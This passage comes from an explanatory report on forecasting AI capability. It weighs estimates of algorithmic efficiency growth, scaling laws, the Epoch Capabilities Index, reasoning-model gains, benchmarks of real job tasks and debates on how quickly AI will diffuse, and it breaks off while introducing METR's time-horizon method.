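| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Personal judgement | Published estimates, with an allowance for post-training | About 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The two threefold estimates do not confirm each other, because one concerns the cost of training a model and the other the cost of running it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author admits having no experience of training language models, argues that prices have fallen mainly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation could lower running costs even if training at the frontier became no more efficient.

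The same essay warns against double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of peak speed, then drop to 40% when it connects more of them, and its engineers bring them back to 60%. The engineers may well see this as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but a forecaster who calculates compute from the number of chips and their achieved speed has already counted it. The essay suggests that the estimate of about fourfold a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025 may include this kind of overlap.

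Post-training is a larger gap in the evidence. Developers publish too little about it for anyone to fit a trend, so most estimates miss at least part of its contribution. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models gave a one-off gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though such models cost more to run. Anson Ho's tenfold judgement includes post-training, which is one reason it exceeds the older figures.

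### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

A developer can use better methods to match an existing model with less compute, or to build a model that surpasses all the others. MIRI measured the first kind of gain, called catch-up. Forecasting when AI will first reach a new level of capability requires knowing how much algorithmic progress improves the largest training runs each year, and that rate is probably a good deal lower than the catch-up rate.

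Catch-up is faster partly because developers can learn from the model they are trying to match. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute. This saving was possible only because BERT already existed. Later developers also know that their target is achievable, and they have more time to tune their models to the benchmarks. The first model to reach a given level of capability may also have been unusually wasteful, which makes the next one look like a breakthrough.

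Suppose a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls 16-fold a year, a follower could do so two years later with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 1.1 × 10²⁵ if it falls threefold a year. This difference matters to a regulator estimating how many organisations will soon be able to build today's most dangerous models. But applying a catch-up rate of 16-fold or 60-fold a year to the frontier would wrongly assume that the leading developers also have a more capable model to distil.

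### Selection bias

The equation of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers clearly have better methods, and that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. As a result, the fitted equation overestimates or underestimates compute's contribution.

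An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A small lab uses 10²⁴ FLOP in the first year and 10²⁵ in the second, while a large lab uses ten times as much in each year. Both labs' methods become 3.2 times as efficient between the two years, which adds 5 points. One lab's methods may also be 3.2 times as efficient as the other's in both years. The analyst knows only the compute, the dates and the scores.

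| Lab with better methods | Small lab's scores | Large lab's scores | Apparent value of 10× compute | Estimated yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, then 15 | 10, then 25 | 10 points | 3.2× |
| Large lab | 0, then 15 | 15, then 30 | 15 points | 1× (no progress) |
| Small lab | 5, then 20 | 10, then 25 | 5 points | 100× |

The true gain is 3.2-fold in every row. If the large lab has the better methods, 10²⁵ FLOP yields 15 points in both years, so the analyst concludes that methods have not improved. If the small lab has them, 10²⁵ FLOP yields 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second. Extra compute then seems to add only 5 points per tenfold increase, so the analyst counts the 10-point rise as a hundredfold gain.

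Whitfill ran a more realistic simulation using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 paper, with true progress set at 45% a year. The standard fit gave 16.5% when developers with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to use less (−0.5). The exact figures depend on how much he assumed developers' methods vary.

It is unclear whether the bias makes the published estimates too low or too high in practice. They would be too low if the richest companies also have the best engineers. But a company with better methods may see less need for a huge training run, which would make the estimates too high. Whitfill finds a hint that they are too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent β for data is about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Since the fit divides by β to obtain the rate of progress, the published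 rate could be nine times too high. The correction applies to the logarithm of growth (ln 3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.12), so threefold growth a year would fall to 1.13-fold.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 paper attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset. Ho nonetheless calls the criticism of his own paper "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A rate as low as 1.13 is hard to reconcile with the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, and *A Rosetta Stone* avoids part of the bias by measuring the return on compute within model families. Whitfill's criticism supports widening the interval in both directions more than it supports cutting the central estimate ninefold.

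### How much of the gain comes from data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data explains most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, pay experts to write more and have other models generate examples for the tasks they care about. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms themselves have recently begun to contribute more, for instance in reinforcement learning.

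Patel and Han tested the idea by taking a published model recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, training small models on combinations of the two, and measuring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset was a small collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes to a 3.7-fold increase.

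Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so they seem to overlap a good deal. The experiment left out synthetic data and most of the inventions that make very large training runs possible, so 1.57 is probably a low estimate. The advantage of better data may also be smaller at the frontier, because a large model can absorb poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity.

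A comparison of GPT-2 with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model released seven years later, supports the same conclusion. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at one six-hundredth of the training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* offers a guess at the breakdown: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from data. Without hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The individual factors are uncertain, but the total is a useful check on claims of tenfold annual growth, which would compound to a ten-million-fold gain over seven years.

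Better data counts as algorithmic efficiency by definition, so none of this lowers the estimates, but it does affect how far they apply. Filtering draws on a fixed stock of text, so developers cannot keep selecting better subsets forever. New data costs money. Anson Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Synthetic data also takes compute to produce, and analysts usually leave that compute out of the new model's training total. Data that experts write for programming mostly helps with programming, so an efficiency gain on coding benchmarks may not carry over to other work.

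### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most components accounted for less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for three further improvements raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a 290-fold gap.

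They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In the version of the paper that Anson Ho discusses, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A later revision gives 7.9 and 29 at similar scales.

The reason is that error falls at different rates in the two networks. Apart from the part that no model can remove,

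error = *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute and *A* and α are constants for each type of network. The revised paper puts α at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If both networks must reach the same error, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *C*^0.39. Each tenfold increase in its compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

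Extending the original results to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, which would close the gap. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷, so the extrapolation spans at least five orders of magnitude. The revision lowers the total to 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the fit still matches the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues concede that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale, and that better tuning might narrow the gap.

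The experiments themselves are good evidence that the advantage grows with scale. They are poor evidence for any particular total at the frontier.

In the revised reconstruction, the switch to Transformers and the adoption of Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size against data account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes happened years ago, but developers have kept benefiting from them because they have kept increasing compute, and in a standard estimate this looks like a steady stream of new methods. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that also use mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against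 that baseline is zero.

### What happens if compute slows

If some of the gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on scale, slower compute growth will also slow efficiency growth. Forecasters usually multiply the two growth rates as if they were independent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates the effect of this dependence from the paper's earlier figures. With compute rising as it did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, growing 3.3-fold a year. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months, growing 1.9-fold a year. Nearly all of the growth at fixed compute came from the invention of the Transformer, which developers cannot repeat.

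*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in *A* achieves nothing until compute grows.

The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose compute has grown fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, and that a fixed share of the efficiency gain (in logarithms) rises and falls with compute growth. The table shows how fast effective compute would then grow.

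| Share that depends on scale | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15× | 7.5× | 3× |
| Half | 15× | 5.9× | 1.7× |
| 88% | 15× | 4.9× | 1.1× |

The past data fit all three rows equally well because compute grew rapidly throughout. Their predictions differ only when growth in compute slows, which is when a forecaster most needs to know which row is right.

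There are reasons to doubt the bottom row. Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Researchers with growing budgets also have good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale, and might find different methods if their budgets stopped growing. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reward it, but acknowledges that nobody has measured this cleanly.

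### Which range to carry forward

The table below shows three rates of efficiency growth projected over five years. The last column is based on physical compute tripling every year, which is near the low end of the central estimate for growth through 2030.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over five years | Growth in effective compute over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32× | 7,800× |
| 3× | 243× | 59,000× |
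| 10× | 100,000× | 24 million× |

The highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of about 3,100. Assuming fivefold rather than 2.5-fold annual growth in physical compute changes a five-year projection by a factor of only 32. Most of the uncertainty about future effective compute therefore comes from algorithmic efficiency.

The effect on a capability forecast is smaller than these numbers suggest. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, past progress took far more effective compute, so each further tenfold increase in effective compute must add less capability. If a forecaster uses the same rate to interpret the past and project the future, much of the error cancels, as long as compute and efficiency keep growing as before. A forecaster who takes the value of effective compute from a source that assumed threefold growth, but then projects tenfold growth, will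 badly overestimate progress.

A sensible range for efficiency growth at the frontier is 2- to 10-fold a year, with 3-fold as the central value. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues is near the bottom of this range, and Anson Ho's judgement is at the top. Threefold is deliberately cautious. Post-training is a reason to choose a higher figure, and gains that depend on scale are a reason to choose a lower one. Ho's interval extends to 50-fold, so rates above 10-fold deserve some probability, but not because of catch-up estimates. If compute growth slows, the forecaster should lower the efficiency rate as well, to around twofold if compute growth halves and to between 1.1- and 2-fold if it stops. MIRI's range of 16- to 60-fold should be used only to forecast how soon other developers will match a model that already exists.

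## Converting inputs into capability and useful work

Growth in effective compute matters to a forecast only if it makes AI systems more capable. A forecaster can trace the connection in three steps, with weaker evidence at each one: from compute to prediction error, from inputs to benchmark scores, and from scores to useful work.

### From compute to prediction error

During pre-training, developers measure a model's error as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the error to zero.

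In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that error fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

*L* = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^α

Here *L* is the prediction error, *C* is training compute, *C*₀ is a constant that sets the scale, and α determines how fast the error falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05, assuming the developer divides compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

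Hoffmann and colleagues, whose rule of 20 tokens per weight came from the same 2022 study, used a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

As before, *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens and *E* the error that no model can remove. Their fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They concluded that developers had been building models too large for their training data. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most benchmarks, although the two took about the same compute to train. The last row of the table applies the formula to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and data.

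| Model | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| Hypothetical | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 |

The hypothetical model uses a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, but its total error is only 6% lower. Most of Chinchilla's error is the 1.69 that no model can remove. The removable part falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Scaling can look hopeless or quite effective, depending partly on which of these two reductions a writer reports.

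Scaling laws have predicted error well. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The fitted constants are less certain. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice in 2022. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula to data they had reconstructed from the study's charts. They raised *E*, the error that scaling cannot remove, to about 1.82, which leaves roughly a third less error for scaling to remove from Chinchilla. Each law also describes one training recipe on one kind of data, and neither covers reinforcement learning.

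### What a small drop in error is worth

These curves measure error on the average token, which is not what users or forecasters care about. Sceptics are right that the curves show diminishing returns. Each further 11% cut in this error costs ten times as much as the previous one, so a developer who can no longer multiply spending will soon stop reducing it.

A model that has learned grammar and common phrases can already predict most tokens, and further training barely changes those predictions. A few tokens depend on following an argument or finishing a calculation. If one token in 200 is of this kind, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 90%, average error falls by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 200, or about 0.0075. This is less than half a percent of Chinchilla's error, yet the better model can now solve most of these problems.

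The example shows that a small drop in error can come with a large gain in ability, but not that every small drop does. A model could reduce its error by the same amount by memorising rare names, and the scaling law would not reveal the difference.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about whether task performance can jump while error falls smoothly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

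Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model has an independent probability *p* of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Giving credit for each digit makes the improvement look gradual.

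This makes emergence less mysterious, but a forecaster still has to predict when the whole answer will be right, because a total with four correct digits out of five is of little use to an accountant. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pre-training error fell below a threshold, even when they scored the tasks on a continuous scale. Ability can therefore improve unexpectedly while error falls smoothly, and a model's failure at a task today is weak evidence that somewhat larger models will fail too.

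### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks are poor instruments for long trends, because a model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near zero and one far above it scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to get around this. As Ho and colleagues explain, the method gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve connects them:

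expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is its slope. On multiple-choice tests the curve starts at the score from random guessing instead of zero. A computer searches for the values of *c*, *d* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together. The scale itself is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

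Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 would score 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, one at 160 would score 88% and one at 170 would score 98%. A ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the range and 10 near the top. Epoch AI publishes these curves so that readers can convert an ECI value into the scores it implies on particular tests.

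Equal distances on the index are not necessarily equal steps in ability. *General capability*, a forum essay on the difficulty of measuring AI, compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the size of the intervals. A straight line on the index therefore results partly from the formula. A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and hardly better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both patterns.

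The earlier work on algorithmic efficiency gives a rough way to convert compute into ECI points. Ho and colleagues describe a year of progress, 0.6 units on their original scale, as about the size of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is 12 points on the ECI. They also estimate that capability rises by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one. Together, these figures imply that ten times the training compute, with the same methods, adds about 8 ECI points. The compute estimate is based on Meta's Llama models from 2023 and 2024, so it may not hold for current training methods.

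### The faster trend since 2024

The best ECI score rose by 14 points a year between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and June 2026, according to Epoch AI. The trend for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, was 6 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models also starts about 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models. At 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, this jump is equivalent to a roughly fourfold increase, somewhat less than the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg attributed to reasoning.

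An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data up to December 2025 and put the break in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The two analyses found nearly the same slope after the break, but their dates suggest different causes. The arrival of reasoning models could explain a break in September 2024 but not one in April, five months earlier.

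The scores of the non-reasoning models give some support to the earlier date. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had almost a year before. A line fitted from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 rises by about 11 points a year, not 6. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from a flat year after GPT-4, and non-reasoning models had already begun to improve quickly. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130, and a slope fitted to one year of fast improvement is no more trustworthy than one fitted to two uneven years.

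Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more formally for a break in the trend on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released over the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions overall came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so we cannot tell from these data how growth will continue.

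The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the results. An economist forecasting the automation of legal or managerial work should therefore not assume that progress there has also doubled in speed.

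In November 2026 the index switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best fit. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised how it handles perfect scores. No finite capability produces a score of exactly 100% on the S-curve, so the analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. On the invented benchmark above, replacing it with 99% implies a capability 23 points above the difficulty, while 99.9% implies 35 points. Other benchmarks will dilute this effect, but it could matter for the newest models, which get the most perfect scores.

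Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, which Epoch AI describes as higher than predicted by the trend before GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September trend line, extended to mid-November, gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of the range. Part of the 6-point difference could come from the revised method, so a forecaster should refit all the scores on the new scale before concluding that progress has accelerated again.

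### Projecting the index from the inputs

A forecaster can project the ECI by assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute will go on adding as many points as it has since 2024. The annual gain then changes in proportion to the logarithm of growth in effective compute. Suppose physical compute grew fivefold a year during the 14-point trend and will now grow threefold. If efficiency has improved threefold a year throughout, effective compute grew 15-fold a year and will grow ninefold, so

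future gain = 14 × ln 9 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 11 points a year

The disputed rate of efficiency growth makes little difference here, as long as the forecaster uses the same rate for the past and the future. The gain is 10.9 points if efficiency doubles every year and 12.2 points if it grows tenfold.

The calculation can still fail in two ways. Efficiency gains may slow when compute growth does, as they would if many of them depend on scale. The 14-point trend may also include one-off gains from reinforcement learning and longer inference, which a forecaster should not count again.

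### What reinforcement learning and longer inference added

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks trained models to write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers could then improve results by letting models write for longer, without training them further.

A simple form of the same idea is to make many attempts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a program can check whether a solution is correct, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred will succeed 99% of the time. Without a reliable check, there is no way to tell which of the hundred answers to submit. This is one reason extra inference has helped most in mathematics and programming, where solutions can often be checked automatically.

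Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains are expensive and will be hard to repeat. From OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models, he estimated that a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improved performance as much as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Developers could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning made up a tiny part of total training compute. If its share is 0.1%, a hundredfold increase raises the cost of training by about 10%. Once its share reaches half, the same increase multiplies the cost by about 50.

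Ord also points out that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model is used. The ECI doesn't account for this difference, because it takes a model's best result on each benchmark regardless of what the run cost. Part of the rise in ECI scores since 2024 therefore reflects more spending per question.

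His argument is a good reason to treat some of the gain as temporary, but no slowdown has appeared yet. Scores kept rising at about the same rate for more than a year after OpenAI's early charts, and the record of 174 came later still. Developers may have found better ways to do reinforcement learning, which would not show up in charts of one company's early models. Inference also gets cheaper. If the cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a hundredfold increase in the inference a task needs will be offset in a little over three years.

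Cost also has to be compared with the value of the work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that costs on AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, ranged from $0.04 a task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5. A company would happily pay $31 to replace several days of professional work, but only if the result were good enough to use.

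### Whether models can do whole jobs

A benchmark usually supplies clear instructions, all the necessary information and an answer that a computer can mark, but employees often have to find out what the client wants and which of three spreadsheets is current. In Epoch AI's essay *how close is ai to taking my job*, a researcher proposed testing AI directly on tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the tests as models improve, and he began with his own job.

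Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because the models were current and the people setting the standard knew what the work required. However, it comes from a single research organisation, and a model can miss the standard by a little or a lot. A model that misses it may still save an employee several hours a week.

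Larger tests give similar results, although most used older models. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gives agents paid freelance projects such as game development, product design and data analysis. When the index launched, a panel of 40 people judged that the best agent produced work a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By mid-2026 the best result was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. On AA-Briefcase, where models piece together multi-week projects from thousands of emails, messages and transcripts, Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

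BankerToolBench tests AI models on the work of junior investment bankers. Bankers wrote its 100 tasks, which took a person five hours each on average. Each task is marked against about 150 criteria. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that the bankers who reviewed the outputs found none fit to send to a client. They judged that 13% needed light edits and 27% were unusable. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, failed nearly half the criteria.

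Agents did better on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, completing about a quarter of the assignments, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Results also depend on which jobs a test includes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first across their 206 tasks but did badly at software engineering. Such a test is useful for tracking the frontier, but its results don't represent the whole economy.

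Low pass rates today do not necessarily mean slow progress, for the same reason that exact-match scoring makes abilities seem to emerge suddenly. If a task has 150 independent criteria and a model has a 97% chance of meeting each one, it meets all of them only 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 99.5% lifts the pass rate to 47%. GPT-5.4 was far below that level on the bankers' tasks. Fable 5 may be closer on AA-Briefcase, where The Decoder notes that stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details scattered across several sources. A forecaster should therefore track the share of criteria met as well as the share of tasks passed, since the first will usually start rising earlier.

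### What happens to developers' output

Another way to measure useful work is to see whether people produce more when they use AI. Software is the best place to look because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed public records.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not, before and after adoption. Projects with Cursor produced much more code at first, but the increase soon faded. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic quality checks, and these changes lasted. Statistical analysis suggests that the accumulated problems then slowed the projects down. The study covers tools from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may write cleaner code or repair the old code.

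MIT Sloan's account of a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, published in September 2026, reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A standard formula for bottlenecks shows how a large gain in one activity can produce a small gain overall. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

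overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

A rise of 180% means *k* is 2.8. An overall speed-up of 1.3 then implies that coding makes up about 36% of the work of producing a release. Even instant coding would raise the speed-up to only 1.56, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. The calculation is rough, since coding activity is not the same as coding speed and 180% is the highest figure in the study. It also assumes that AI never takes over the other 64%. An Automated Coder would have to do much of that work too, so developers' output so far is weaker evidence about AI that replaces developers than about AI that assists them.

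The lack of extra downloads is harder to interpret. People have limited time to try new software, so more releases may divide the same attention. The new releases may also be less worth having.

### Open-ended research

The ability to do AI research matters especially to forecasters, because systems that had it would speed up their own development. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

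Two case studies cannot establish a success rate, and researchers may judge a machine's attempt at their own project harshly. The difference between the engineering and research results is still informative. A program can check whether code runs, so reinforcement learning can improve that skill directly, but there is no comparable check for whether an experiment answers an interesting question. If this explains the result, AI could automate software engineering well before research, and forecasters should not treat automated engineering as evidence that automated research is close.

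### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even rapid gains in capability will change the economy slowly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, adoption by individuals, and diffusion, in which organisations and laws slowly adapt. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

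They give several reasons. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around it, which took about 40 years. Hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes are dangerous adopt new systems cautiously, and regulation often requires them to. Much of the knowledge needed to do a job exists only inside organisations, so developers can get it only by deploying AI there and learning from its mistakes. Exams are also a poor guide to professional work, because passing the bar exam shows that a model knows the law but not that it can do a lawyer's daily work.

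Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about diffusion even if the pattern-matching objection is wrong and language models have no ceiling. The results from tests of whole jobs and the gap between coding activity and releases are what we would expect if they are right, but they would also fit with models being only a year or two short of reliable.

The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that people have taken up language models much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers' permission, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job much as a new employee does. Its most important point is that AI companies write their own software, run their own experiments and need no regulator's approval to automate either. If AI speeds up AI research, capability could advance a long way before hospitals or courts have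 changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research can so easily become independent of the outside world, because they think further progress will need data and feedback from real use. The bottleneck formula supports their view while people still do a large part of the research, but supports the AI Futures Project's view if that part shrinks to almost nothing. Early evidence from Kirgis and colleagues suggests that the human part has not shrunk that far.

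The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In a joint statement in November 2025, members of both agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably be saturated soon, and that AI would behave like a normal technology until it came much closer to full human ability. They still disagree about how soon AI will reach that level. Slow diffusion is a strong reason to forecast measurable economic change later than capability alone suggests. It matters much less when forecasting an Automated Coder, because the company that builds the first one will probably also be the first to use it.

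## Deciding how long a trend will last

A trend line gives a rate of growth, but the forecaster still has to decide how many years to extend it. METR's time horizon is a useful case because people extrapolate it more than almost any other measure of AI capability. Critics have published a rival curve for it, which has since been tested against newer models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. Each AI agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as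 a pass or a fail.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

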